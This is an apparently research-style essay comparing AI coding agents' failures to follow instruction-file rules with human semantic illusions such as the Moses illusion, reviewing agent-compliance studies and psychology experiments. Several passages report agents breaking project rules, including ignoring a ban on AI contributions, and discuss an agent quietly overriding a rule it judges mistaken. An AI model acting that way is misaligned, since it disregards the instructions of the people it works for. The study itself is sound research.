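# Shallow processing of instructions as a cause of instruction-following failures in AI agents

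## The question and the rival explanations for an ignored instruction

Most people say "two" if someone asks them how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Speckmann and Unkelbach note in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020) that many people make this mistake, known as the Moses illusion, even though they know that Noah filled the Ark in the Bible.

The Moses illusion is the best-known semantic illusion, a failure to notice a wrong word or false assumption in a sentence despite knowing enough to spot it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as repairing software for people, sometimes break a plain instruction in a way that seems similar, doing the ordinary version of the job and leaving out the one unusual requirement. It is unclear how similar the two failures are, because an agent can break an instruction for several other reasons, some unrelated to how closely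 it read.

An invented example helps distinguish the reasons. A small Python program imports customer records every night, but it crashes whenever a record has an empty date. Its developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The project's standing rules include the line "For status messages, use print, not the logging library." The usual advice to Python programmers is the opposite, because the logging library can add times and severity levels, but this program runs under an old scheduler that keeps only printed text. The agent finds the bug, makes the import skip records with empty dates, runs the tests and reports success. But its new code uses the logging library to report each skipped record.

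### Models, agents and instruction files

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then train it further to follow instructions. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it act. The model writes a request to open a file or run a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

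The context is all the text the model can use at a given moment. In the invented case, it holds general instructions from the agent's maker, the project's rules, the developer's request, and every file and test result the agent has received so far. Many models have a thinking mode, in which they write intermediate reasoning before answering or acting, and that reasoning becomes part of the context.

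The odd rule about print sits in an instruction file, where a team keeps standing rules for coding agents alongside its project. AGENTS.md is an open format for such files. Its developers call it "a README for agents" and count more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks for a file called CLAUDE.md and loads it at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration", so nothing in the software stops the model from breaking a rule in it. A user who wants a guarantee has to install a hook, which blocks a forbidden action even if the model attempts it.

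It is hard to measure how often agents follow such rules in practice. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 rules from real instruction files against the code changes that agents made while those rules were in force. The agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every change where the rule applied, and 37.3% in none. These figures are rough because the median rule applied to only three changes and, in a spot check, about three in ten of the automatic checking scripts did not test the rule faithfully. Voria and colleagues looked only at the finished code, so the study does not establish why agents failed to follow rules.

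The experiment closest to the invented case suggests that the agent's lapse is not the usual outcome. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, such as print versus logging. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. So current agents can write either version, and they mostly write the one the file asks for. However, each task contained four or five such conflicts, which may have made them harder to overlook than a single odd line in an otherwise ordinary file.

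### A definition by behaviour

A constraint is one specific requirement or prohibition in an instruction. A model's default behaviour is what it does on the task when the constraint is left out of its instructions. A model shows shallow processing of a constraint when its output follows this default even though the constraint was in the context and the model could have met it. Researchers can check each part of this definition without looking inside the model. They can read the record of the run to see what was in the context, run the task again without the constraint to see the default, and use a simple request, such as one for a print statement, to test whether the model can do what the constraint requires.

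The idea of shallow processing comes from psychology. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) summarises the theory of good-enough processing, which holds that people represent a sentence only well enough for their goal and accept occasional errors to save mental effort. Models plausibly make similar errors, but there is no direct equivalent in them of saving effort.

In the usual transformer design, as *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) describes it, every token passes through the same fixed number of layers, or stages of calculation, so a common word in a predictable sentence gets as much computation as a rare word in a strange one. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) also describes a fixed amount of computation per token as the norm for large language models. A standard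 model therefore cannot skim an occasional rule, as a tired reader might, by spending less computation on its tokens.

Tokens do differ in how much influence they have. At each step, a mechanism called attention forms a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, and a token with a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the result, however much computation went into it. Some newer models leave some tokens out altogether. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an "indexer" that scores all the preceding tokens and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the attention step. *HiSparse* (2026) explains that in such designs the unselected entries take no part in the current calculation. The model makes a new selection for each new token, so the words of the rule can be absent at one step and present at the next.

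Thinking mode comes closest to human effort, because each extra token of reasoning adds computation and the reasoning may restate the rule just before the agent acts. Outside thinking mode, "shallow" has to mean that the constraint had little influence on the model's output.

### Other ways to break the same rule

The definition excludes cases in which the rule was missing from the context or beyond the model's ability. It still includes cases in which the model fully processed the rule and broke it anyway, so a failure that fits the definition may or may not have a Moses-like cause.

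The simplest rival explanation is that the agent never opened the file containing the rule. Claude Code would have loaded CLAUDE.md automatically, but the developer might have put the line in a contributor guide instead. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents tasks from open-source projects whose policies on AI contributions were mostly in such files. Without being told to look for the policies, the agents opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations occurred in runs where they hadn't opened it. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) told agents where the project's policies were and asked them to look there first, but the agents tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of runs. When the researchers put the policies in a local file, the agents opened it in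 91.6% of runs. Yet among runs that fixed the bug, the average number of broken policies fell only from 7.7 to 6.6, out of roughly 23 that applied. Unread rules account for many violations in ordinary use, but many remain once the text is in the context. For any single run, a log of the files the agent opened is enough to check whether it opened the rule.

A rule can also be present at the start of a task but lost before the agent needs it. When the context fills up, agent software compacts it by replacing older material with a summary. According to a guide by the software vendor Plannotator, Claude Code then restores the rules from the project's main folder, but reloads those from a subfolder only when it next reads a file there. Or the rule may stay in the context but lose influence as other material accumulates after it. The natural test is to vary the task length, by giving the agent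 the same bug fix right after the rule and again after hours of other work.

Long sessions also bring new demands, so the effect of length has to be tested separately. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models develop research proposals under fixed constraints. In some conversations the user kept asking for a more novel or more elaborate proposal, and in others the user only wrote "Continue." Adherence was lower after the demanding turns than after the same number of neutral ones, so length alone could not explain the loss.

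Kruthof also used a recall probe, which asked the model to restate its constraints, and ran it on a separate copy of the conversation so that the answer could not affect later work. The models restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy. But according to an AI judge, between 7.9% and 93.4% of the proposals written under pressure, depending on the model, stretched or broke at least one constraint. A second AI judge was harsher on every model. A correct answer to the probe shows that the rule is still available to the model, but not how much weight it had while the model was writing. Correct recall is therefore compatible with shallow processing, just as people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark can often name Noah a moment later.

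A failed probe also needs careful interpretation, because a model may follow an instruction it cannot report. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes further training that raised a model's compliance with certain constraints from 4% to 90% while its ability to list them fell from 0.48 to 0.16 on a five-point scale. Those constraints came from training rather than the context, so the result applies only loosely to instructions given in context.

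An agent may also ignore a rule that registered, meaning there is evidence the model took it in, whether or not it complied. The agent's reasoning might note that this project uses print, and a few steps later the agent might still import the logging library, because countless Python programs in its training data handle a skipped record that way. In that case, the agent followed habit instead of the rule. Running the task without the rule shows whether the habit exists. If the agent uses print unprompted, habit cannot explain the logging call. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) used such runs to identify against-default rules, which ask for something other than the default behaviour, and all 12 models tested did worse on them. That result fits shallow processing equally well, since a model that missed the rule would also fall back on its default.

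The agent may also have noticed the rule and set it aside for something it ranked higher. The other modules in the project may all use logging, and the agent may have preferred consistency. Xu and Wu found that one sentence can easily shift such rankings. Claude Code pointed out the clash between file and code in 79 of 80 runs and still followed the file. But when the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instructions giving the existing code precedence, the two agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices. An agent with that sentence in its context would be right to use logging in a project full of logging calls, even if the project's file asked for something else.

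An agent's silence about a conflict is weak evidence that it missed something. Codex CLI also followed the file, yet it mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. A result from Yang and colleagues is harder to interpret. They quoted a project's ban on AI contributions word for word in the file that agents load automatically, but three of the four agents never declined the work, and the fourth declined in 3 of 30 runs. The agents may have put the request to fix the bug ahead of the ban, or they may not have registered the ban, and the outcome would look the same in both cases.

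Raising the stakes can help distinguish shallow processing from a judgment that the rule is unimportant. An agent that made that judgment should reconsider it when told that a lost status message will halt the morning's billing. The warning should concern the job as a whole and not mention print, because a warning attached to the rule also makes the rule more noticeable and might correct shallow processing too. In people, Speckmann and Unkelbach found that paying for correct answers reduced the Moses illusion only slightly, which is evidence against a simple lack of motivation as its cause.

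Finally, the agent may have understood the rule but been unable to carry it out. This is very unlikely for a print statement, and asking the agent for a two-line script that prints a message would rule it out. It is a serious possibility for exact word counts or elaborate formats. Testing one skill alone can also miss an inability, because a model may follow each rule separately but fail when it has to follow many at once. Huang and colleagues' tasks each had 25 to 35 rules.

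For the invented case, the explanations lead one to expect the following results.

| Explanation | Recall probe | Rule withheld | Shorter task | Higher stakes | Skill alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened | Fails | Logging | Little change | Little change | Succeeds |
| Dropped out of the context | Fails after the loss | Logging | Rule kept | Little change | Succeeds |
| Faded | Mostly succeeds | Logging | Rule kept more often | Uncertain | Succeeds |
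| Registered, but habit prevailed | Succeeds | Logging | Little change | Uncertain | Succeeds |
| Knowingly outranked | Succeeds | Logging or print | Little change | Rule kept more often | Succeeds |
| Could not comply | Succeeds | Logging or print | Little change | Little change | Fails |
| Shallow processing | Succeeds | Logging | Little change | Small change, if models resemble people | Succeeds |

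### A prediction about similarity

Habit and shallow processing are nearly impossible to tell apart with these tests, but a finding from the human experiments offers another way to distinguish them. Moses fools people because he resembles Noah, but the illusion disappears when the question names Nixon instead. One explanation, called partial matching, is that people accept a question when enough of its terms, though not all, match what they remember.

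The rule in the invented case is a near match of this kind. "Use logging, not print" is familiar advice, and the developer's rule swaps the two terms. If agents process constraints shallowly, they should miss this rule more often than an obviously odd one, such as an order to begin every status message with the word "pineapple". Habit alone gives no reason to expect that difference. Both rules run against the default, since an agent would almost never write "pineapple" unprompted. If habit causes the failures, their rate should depend on how strong the default is, not on how strange the rule looks.

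A fair comparison would use rules equally easy to carry out and opposed to equally strong defaults. It would also count only cases where the agent breaks a rule without saying so, because an agent might assume an absurd rule is a mistake and openly decline to follow it.

The parallel with the Moses question is limited because a cooperative listener may forgive the error in that question. Whoever asked presumably meant Noah, so "two" is a helpful reply. Speckmann and Unkelbach doubt that forgiveness explains the illusion, since their participants still gave the Moses-type answer to almost half of the faulty questions when "can't say" was one of the choices. But forgiveness is at least a reasonable response to such a question. A constraint, however, is binding. The developer meant print, no charitable reading of the rule allows a logging call, and the scheduler will discard the logged message.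 An agent could come closest to forgiveness by taking the rule for a slip, because the usual advice is the opposite, and quietly correcting it, but that agent would have registered the rule before overruling it.

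## Experiments on what readers miss

The idea that people miss a near match more easily than an obvious oddity comes from experiments that began in 1981, when the psychologists Erickson and Mattson tested the Moses question in the laboratory. They showed people general-knowledge questions on a computer, four of which contained a wrong term, and warned them that some questions might be unanswerable. Speckmann and Unkelbach report that participants answered those four as if the term were correct 52.3% of the time, although they knew enough to spot the error.

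In a second study, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people to mark each one true or false. The illusion rate fell to 26.5%. The new wording put the wrong name at the front of the sentence, where it should attract more attention, but it also changed the task. People judging a statement have to check all of it, while people answering a question can stop as soon as the answer comes to mind. The true-or-false format may therefore explain as much of the drop as the position of the name. Büttner (2002), whose doctoral thesis *Moses and the Ark* tabulates twenty years of these experiments, notes that Erickson and Mattson did not think focus was the root of the illusion.

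Their third study varied the wrong name. People still missed the error when the name was close in meaning to the right one, such as Adam or Abraham, who like Moses are figures from the early books of the Bible. The illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon. Summaries of this study differ on the size of the effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach again give 52.3% for the related names, while Büttner lists 35.8% for the standard wordings and 33.2% for other names with a similar meaning.

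### Similar in meaning or in sound

Erickson and Mattson also tried names that only sounded like the right one. These produced illusions 13.5% of the time on average, but almost all of the effect came from one item. The rates for the four items in Büttner's table are 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%.

The evidence on similarity of meaning is more consistent. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, people accepted 29% of the false statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one and 16% when it was only loosely related. They also took longer to catch the error when the name was closely related. Van Oostendorp and Kok then had participants memorise pairs that linked a wrong name with other concepts from the sentence in which it would later appear. This raised the illusion rate from 17% to 32% for loosely related names and from 30% to 44% for closely related ones. This is better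 evidence than a comparison of Moses with Nixon, because the names stayed the same and only the strength of the association changed.

Shafto and MacKay returned to similarity in sound in 2000 with what they called the Armstrong illusion. When they asked for the famous line that Louis Armstrong uttered on first setting foot on the moon, people often gave Neil Armstrong's. They also tested a "mega-Moses" illusion, in which the wrong name resembles the right one in both sound and meaning. Büttner describes one of their questions, about the impeachment of the former vice president Andrew Johnson in 1868. Of the names that could replace his, Samuel Johnson shares only the surname, and Theodore Roosevelt, like Andrew Johnson, became president after an assassination. Lyndon Johnson shares both features, so his name should be the hardest of the three to catch. Participants responded correctly to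 91% of questions with an unrelated name, 70% of those with a Moses-type name and 51% of those with a mega-Moses name.

Shafto and MacKay did not check whether participants knew the right names, so some errors may come from not knowing them. Büttner also doubts that sound alone explains the Armstrong illusion. Both Armstrongs were famous Americans, and the surname fits a question about the moon landing whichever first name comes before it.

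### Whether people notice the error and forgive it

In 1991 Reder and Kusbit used two tasks to test whether the illusion occurs because people notice the wrong term in a question and then forgive it. In the literal task, participants had to answer "can't say" whenever a question contained a wrong term. In the gist task, they had to overlook the wrong term and answer as if it were right. If people normally notice the error and forgive it, the literal task should be easier, because participants only have to notice the error.

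The results went the other way. In one of the five experiments, according to Büttner's table, participants were right 76% of the time in the gist condition and 57% in the literal condition, where they gave the illusion answer to about a third of the faulty questions. They were also faster in the gist condition. Speckmann and Unkelbach object that the argument assumes people remember their instructions and stick to them. Participants who went back to answering as they normally do would do well on the gist task and badly on the literal one.

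Speckmann and Unkelbach therefore tested forgiveness by including the right response among the options for every question. In their first experiment, 98 people in Germany answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. The options were the illusion answer, a wrong answer, "can't say" and "don't know". On average, participants chose the illusion answer for 9.74 of the 20 faulty questions, or 49%, and "can't say" for 7.88. They chose "can't say" for only 2.12 of the 20 sound questions, so most of them seem to have understood when to use it.

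Some participants may still have read "can't say" as another way of saying they didn't know, and the illusion answer always came first in the list. The second experiment, with 200 people online, therefore changed the option to "This question can't be answered in this form" and showed half the participants the options in a new order each time. The illusion rate was 52.6% overall and differed little between the fixed and shuffled orders.

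Afterwards, the participants answered direct questions, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark, and got 73.2% of them right. When Speckmann and Unkelbach dropped the items that a participant had got wrong, the illusion rate fell from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion. Even this check may exclude too many items, because seeing a faulty question can make people answer wrongly later. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe an experiment in which people gave the wrong term in a later knowledge test 13.8% of the time if they had seen the faulty question, against 2.7% if they had seen the correct version. Some people who answer "Moses" at the end of such an experiment probably knew the right answer at the start.

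Multiple choice also has a drawback, because seeing "two" next to the question may tempt people who would have hesitated if they had to produce the answer themselves. Speckmann and Unkelbach's rates are higher than Reder and Kusbit's, but the two studies differ in so many ways that the format may not be the reason. Either way, participants were explicitly invited to reject the question, so forgiveness is unlikely to be the main explanation.

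### Partial matching

Reder and Kusbit considered two more explanations before they settled on partial matching. One was that people never take in the wrong word. Erickson and Mattson had already made participants read the questions aloud, and the illusion still occurred. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time and measured how long people spent on each word. If skipping were the cause, people should have spent less time on the wrong word when they missed the error. Kamas and colleagues report that, if anything, they spent more time on it.

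The other explanation was that people take in the wrong word but fail to retrieve the fact that contradicts it. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts shortly before the questions. For example, a participant might read that Clark Kent turns into Superman in a phone booth, and later get a question that puts the change in a toll booth instead. Studying made people faster and more knowledgeable, but it did not make them reliably better at noticing the wrong word. In Büttner's table, the illusion rate for two of the experiments combined is 31% with study and 35% without.

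The remaining possibility was that readers fail when they compare the question with memory, as the partial matching explanation holds. The Ark, the animals and the number of each kind all match the story of Noah, and Moses is similar enough to Noah that readers still accept the match.

Reder and Kusbit reached this account by ruling out alternatives, so it needed separate evidence. Reder and Cleeremans had provided some in 1990 by varying how many terms in the question were associated with the answer. If acceptance depends on overlap, more matching terms should make the wrong one harder to notice. In the literal condition, participants responded correctly to 63% of questions with few matching terms and 34% of questions with many. In the gist condition, where overlap cannot hurt performance, they responded correctly to 66% and 69%, respectively.

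Reder and Cleeremans also proposed modelling the illusion with a small artificial neural network. Büttner explains that such networks are attractive because they can process an incomplete or slightly distorted input with little loss of performance. A network that has learned to produce "two" from a pattern for Noah, the Ark and the animals may also produce it from a similar pattern with Moses in place of Noah. The same tolerance lets people understand a question with a misspelt name.

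Kamas and colleagues asked what people compare, and whether they can be made to compare it more carefully. Their main contribution was to separate two reasons why people might catch more faulty questions, which earlier experiments had mixed up. People may have become better at telling faulty questions from sound ones, which psychologists call an increase in sensitivity, or they may have become readier to call any question faulty, which is a change of bias. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to count the sound questions that people reject, called false alarms, as well as the faulty questions they catch.

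In the first experiment, participants studied facts with one word in capitals. Those who had seen "NOAH took two animals" later gave the illusion answer 24% of the time, compared with 33% when "TWO" had been in capitals. But they also rejected more sound questions, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones, did not reliably improve. In the second experiment, some participants only had to classify questions as faulty or normal. They too became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. Printing the wrong word itself in capitals raised sensitivity slightly, but it also shifted bias, and participants still missed the error a quarter of the time when "MOSES" was in capitals.

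Only one subtle change raised sensitivity without reliably changing bias. Just before the faulty question, participants answered another question about the person in it. "What sea did Moses part?" draws attention to something that distinguishes Moses from Noah, while a question about which religions study his story applies equally to both. The illusion rate was 30% after the distinguishing question, 41% after a question about what the two men share, and 42% after an irrelevant one. Kamas and colleagues concluded that readers match features such as "biblical" and "old man with a beard", rather than whole words. Emphasising a word strengthens all of its features, including the misleading ones.

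This distinction matters for tests of AI agents because a warning that makes a model follow unusual rules more often might only make it more likely to treat ordinary ones as suspect. A test with only unusual rules cannot detect that problem.

### Good-enough processing

Barton and Sanford's 1993 experiments ruled out the possibility, left open by trivia questions, that the illusion is a quirk of memory for names. They asked where the authorities should bury the survivors of an air crash, and everyone knows that survivors are alive. Ferreira and Patson (2007) write in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* that most people overlook the problem, but the rates in Büttner's table vary a great deal with the wording.

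| People to be buried | Share of participants who noticed the problem |
|---|---|
| Survivors | 60% |
| Surviving injured, wounded or maimed | 66% |
| Injured, wounded or maimed | 17.5% |
| Surviving dead | 23% |

Few people noticed the problem when the question about burial referred to the "injured", a word that implies someone is alive but doesn't emphasize it. Fewer than one in four objected to "surviving dead", even though the phrase contradicts itself, presumably because a question about burial leads readers to expect the word "dead".

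The setting had a large effect too. When Barton and Sanford put the question in a short questionnaire about social issues, 26% to 46% of participants noticed the problem after a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% after a bicycle crash. A plane crash brings mass death to mind, which a bicycle crash usually doesn't. Barton and Sanford argued that people don't examine individual words closely when the general situation already supplies enough to answer a question. On this view, readers first check whether a word fits the whole scenario, and examine its meaning in detail only if the fit is poor. Partial matching with a stored fact is a narrower idea, but under both accounts an error is harder to notice when its surroundings are familiar.

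Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro's good-enough theory, set out in *Good enough representations in language comprehension* (2002), extends the point to sentences that contain no error. Ferreira and Patson point out that a listener may only need to reply, carry out an action or nod politely, and that the details often don't matter.

Some evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong analysis that they later have to revise. In "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", the baby first looks like the person Mary is bathing. The rest of the sentence shows that the baby is the one who played, so Mary must have been bathing herself. Yet when researchers ask whether Mary bathed the baby, most people say yes. Christianson et al. (2001) found in a series of experiments that part of the wrong analysis can survive alongside part of the correct one. The question itself might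 have revived the error, so Ferreira and Patson's group asked other participants to recall the sentence instead. Most still recalled that Mary had bathed the baby.

In Ferreira's 2003 experiments, college students heard grammatically simple sentences such as "the dog was bitten by the man" and had to name who did the biting. A large proportion chose the dog, even though the speech was clear and they were under little time pressure. They had no such trouble with "it was the man who bit the dog", although that construction is rarer. Ferreira argues that English speakers use a shortcut, taking the first noun as the doer and the next as the thing acted upon. The shortcut gives the right answer for the rarer sentence but the wrong one for the passive, where the wrong answer is also the more plausible event. Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*,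 replicated the misreading with native speakers, for events that were implausible but not impossible. Researchers still disagree about whether such errors arise during reading or later, when people answer a question about what they read.

Other experiments test how much detail readers retain. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), participants read a short text twice and tried to spot a word that had changed between readings. The results suggest that readers do not always include a word's full meaning in their interpretation, and that they keep more of it when the sentence puts the word in focus. In *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, Sanford, Sturt and colleagues attribute such coarse interpretations to shallow processing. Leaving out detail can be efficient. According to Ferreira and Patson, a reader told that Mary and John saved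 $100 does not seem to decide whether they saved it together or $100 each until the text makes the difference matter.

A misreading that is harder to correct involves the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Readers tend to think it means that no head injury should be ignored, but it literally means that people can ignore every head injury, however trivial. In the same way, "No cake is too small to be shared" means that people can share every cake, however small. The difficulty may go beyond shallow reading, because the reader has to combine "no", "too" and the negative sense of "ignored", and many people struggle to see the literal meaning even after an explanation. Some of these errors may therefore reflect the limits of what people can work out, rather than how hard they tried.

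### Correcting a likely mistake

A rival account holds that readers who "misread" such sentences are often making a sensible guess. Speakers make slips. Ferreira and Patson quote the example "I left the briefcase in my cigar", where a listener who insisted on the literal meaning would misunderstand the speaker. On the rational-correction account, also known as the noisy-channel account, a listener weighs how likely each possible message was to begin with against how likely it was to come out as the words actually heard. In symbols,

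P(message | words) ∝ P(message) × P(words | message).

To apply this to Moses with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 people ask about the animals on the Ark. Of these, 9,900 mean Noah, but one in fifty of them says "Moses" by mistake, which makes 198 slips. The other 100 say "Moses" on purpose, as a trick. When a listener hears "Moses", a slip is then about twice as likely as a trick, so "two" is the right reply. If people who mean Noah hardly ever say "Nixon" by accident, a trick is the more likely explanation when a listener hears "Nixon". The similarity effect is therefore as consistent with rational correction as with partial matching.

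The accounts make different predictions when faulty questions are common. Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were faulty. If half of the 10,000 askers were setting a trick, 5,000 would say "Moses" deliberately and only 100 by mistake, so a rational listener should reject the question. Participants accepted about half of such questions. In Kamas and colleagues' experiments, the correct response also appeared on the screen after every answer, so people had ample opportunity to learn that the errors were deliberate. A defender could plausibly reply that correction is a habit tuned to ordinary conversation, which people cannot switch off during an experiment. But correcting errors without regard to the available evidence is not especially rational, and it is hard to distinguish from partial matching.

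Rational correction works better when the writer's intention is obvious. Hardly anyone would advise people to ignore head injuries, so a reader who extracts the sensible message has probably understood the writer. For the rule about print and logging, the same reasoning would depend on how often developers swap the two terms by mistake. Developers often write such a rule down because they are deliberately departing from the usual advice, so an agent would have little reason to assume a mistake.

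### Whether a missed error still registers

If people correct errors without realising it, their eye movements or brain activity might show some trace of the error even when they report nothing unusual. The most direct tests compare errors that readers notice, errors that they miss, and sentences without an error.

*Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) reports four eye-tracking studies and one study of event-related potentials, which are changes in the brain's electrical activity timed to a particular word. Its opening example is the question "Can a man marry his widow's sister?" Nearly 90% of people answered yes, although a man with a widow is dead. When readers noticed such anomalies, their eye movements were severely disrupted and their brain recordings showed a late positive wave. When readers missed the anomalies, both measures showed some evidence of unconscious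 processing, but Bohan describes these effects as weak and in need of replication.

Bohan and Sanford (2008), in *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, used early and late eye-tracking measures and found that reading was disrupted only when readers also reported the anomaly. They took this as support for shallow processing over silent correction. Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007), in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, found signs in eye movements that readers detect anomalies such as "tranquillizing stimulants" as they read. The two results are compatible if the readers who slowed down were the ones who noticed the anomalies.

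Van Herten and colleagues recorded brain activity while people read that a fox shot a poacher. A word that fits badly with the meaning so far normally produces a wave called the N400, about 400 milliseconds after it appears. Ferreira and Patson report that this sentence produced no N400 but did produce a later wave, the P600, which researchers associate with revising the structure of a sentence. Van Herten and colleagues inferred that readers had first assumed the sensible version, in which the poacher shot the fox, and then ran into the grammar that contradicted it. So a conflict between the plausible meaning and the actual words can register in the brain. But a fox shooting a person is easy to notice. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* (Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues, 2011) says that harder cases are difficult to notice because the wrong word fits the general context so well.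 In those cases, the brain may register the conflict without the reader becoming aware of it, but this has not been established.

### Missed instructions

The most familiar human counterpart to an agent overlooking a constraint is failing an attention check in an online survey, since the respondent misses part of an instruction rather than a false assumption in a trivia question. In these checks, a paragraph that looks like a routine introduction tells respondents to ignore the question below it and click somewhere else, and those who answer the question fail. Both the usual response and the instruction that overrides it are clear. But a respondent may fail because they skipped the paragraph, which corresponds to an agent that never opened the file containing the instruction. A failed check is evidence of shallow processing only if the researcher can show that the respondent read the paragraph,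 for instance by tracking their eyes.

The Moses experiments also test whether people follow an instruction, because participants had to respond "can't say" to any faulty question. Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants could choose that option but often failed to. They failed to notice that the rule applied, rather than missing the rule itself. The closest parallel for an agent would be a conditional instruction, such as one to stop and ask if two customer records seem to describe the same person. The rule about print is different because it applies to every status message, and the agent has no subtle fault to detect first.

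Research on spoken corrections comes closer to the case of an instruction that goes against an expectation already formed. When a speaker says "Turn left I mean turn right at the light", the listener should discard the first direction. Ferreira and Patson describe experiments in which people judged the grammar of sentences such as "I want you to put uh drop the ball". People accepted this less often than "I want you to drop the ball". "Put" needs a destination, as in "put the ball in the cup", and listeners seemed to keep expecting one after the speaker had replaced the verb. They also accepted "drop uh put the ball" more often than "put the ball", as though the abandoned "drop" had made up for the missing destination. Participants only judged sentences, so the results don't show how often listeners would act on an instruction that the speaker had corrected.

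## What makes people read more closely

Psychologists have tried to make people catch the wrong name in the Moses question by emphasizing the name, making the text harder to read, making the reader suspicious or offering money for correct answers. Most of these methods reduce the illusion. But Kamas and colleagues showed that researchers can tell whether people got better at detecting errors or merely became more suspicious only if the experiment also includes questions without errors.

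### Focus on the wrong word

Sentence structure can emphasise one part of a sentence, as in a construction called a cleft. "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" emphasises the name, while "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark" emphasises the number. Brédart and Modolo studied this effect in 1988 and, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's summary, found that the Moses illusion partly depends on which part is emphasised. Kamas and colleagues argue that such findings reflect a change in bias rather than better detection.

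Position alone seems to matter little. Büttner varied sentence length and the position of the wrong word, and neither had a significant effect on the illusion. Of the changes in form, only turning questions into statements had a significant effect, producing fewer illusions. This suggests that when Erickson and Mattson moved Moses to the front of a true-or-false statement, the new task had more effect than the new position, although Büttner's null result cannot exclude a small effect of position.

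There is better evidence that focus affects how much of a word's meaning readers keep. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, describes the materials of the 2004 experiments, in which people read a text twice and looked for a changed word. One version read "It was Jamie who really liked the cider", which emphasises Jamie, and another read "What Jamie really liked was the cider", which emphasises the cider. On the second reading, "cider" became either "beer" or "music". Readers had more trouble spotting a change to a related word outside the focus than a change to an unrelated word in focus. A second experiment kept the sentence the same and shifted the focus with the sentence before it, which made readers wonder either which man had got into trouble or what was going on that night. However, both experiments tested whether readers could compare a word with their memory of the same text,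 and a reader can remember "Moses" perfectly and still not notice that he is the wrong man.

### Hard-to-read text and nearby errors

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in a text. People tend to treat easily read text as familiar, and familiar claims as true. In *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz therefore expected a difficult font to make readers doubt the first answer that came to mind. They gave 32 undergraduates two questions, printed either in black Arial or in grey Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. The first question was sound and asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The second was the Moses question. The instructions warned everyone that some questions might be ill-formed and told them to answer those with "can't say".

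With the easy font, 15 of 17 students answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 with the difficult one. Correct "can't say" responses rose from 1 of 17 to 6 of 15. But the difficult font also reduced correct answers to the question without an error, by the same amount: 15 of 17 students named Switzerland with the easy font and 8 of 15 with the difficult one. In a second experiment, 60 students were asked what swallowed Joshua, with Joshua's name substituted for Jonah's. Illusion answers fell from 14 of 30 with the easy font to 7 of 30 with the difficult one. "Can't say" responses rose from 7 to 12 and correct answers about Switzerland fell from 19 to 15, but neither change was statistically significant.

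Song and Schwarz use the losses on the sound question to argue that the difficult font did more than hold people's attention, since extra attention should not make anyone worse at naming Switzerland. These losses also left the font with almost no overall benefit. Across both questions, students in the first experiment responded correctly 47% of the time with either font. In the second, the figures were 43% with the easy font and 45% with the difficult one. The difficult font seems to have made students abandon their first answer more often, which helps only when that answer is wrong. It did not make them suspect every question, since nobody rejected the Switzerland question as faulty.

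Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, repeated Song and Schwarz's first experiment online with 52 people and a plan registered in advance. Among the 51 who knew that Noah was the right name, 23 of 25 gave the illusion answer with the easy font and 18 of 26 with the difficult one. The difference of 23 percentage points is smaller than the original 35 and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). If one more person in the easy-font group had caught the error, the p-value would have been about 0.10. Song and Schwarz also linked their result to the broader, still disputed claim that difficult text makes people reason more analytically.

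A typo also makes a sentence harder to read, so on the fluency account it might help readers catch a wrong name nearby. Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested this in three studies by adding a second error, such as a typo or a missing word, to the sentence. The second error seemed to distract people from the wrong name. Hsu and Kaiser found no clear evidence that noticing the second error made people process the sentence more deeply, and they suggest that shallow processing may be the default.

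The two sets of results may be compatible. Song and Schwarz predicted that difficulty would lose its effect once people noticed its source, because they would then blame the presentation and stop doubting the content. A typo is an obvious source of difficulty, so readers who notice one may still miss another fault in the same sentence. They may also miss it because they were looking for something wrong and stopped once they found the typo.

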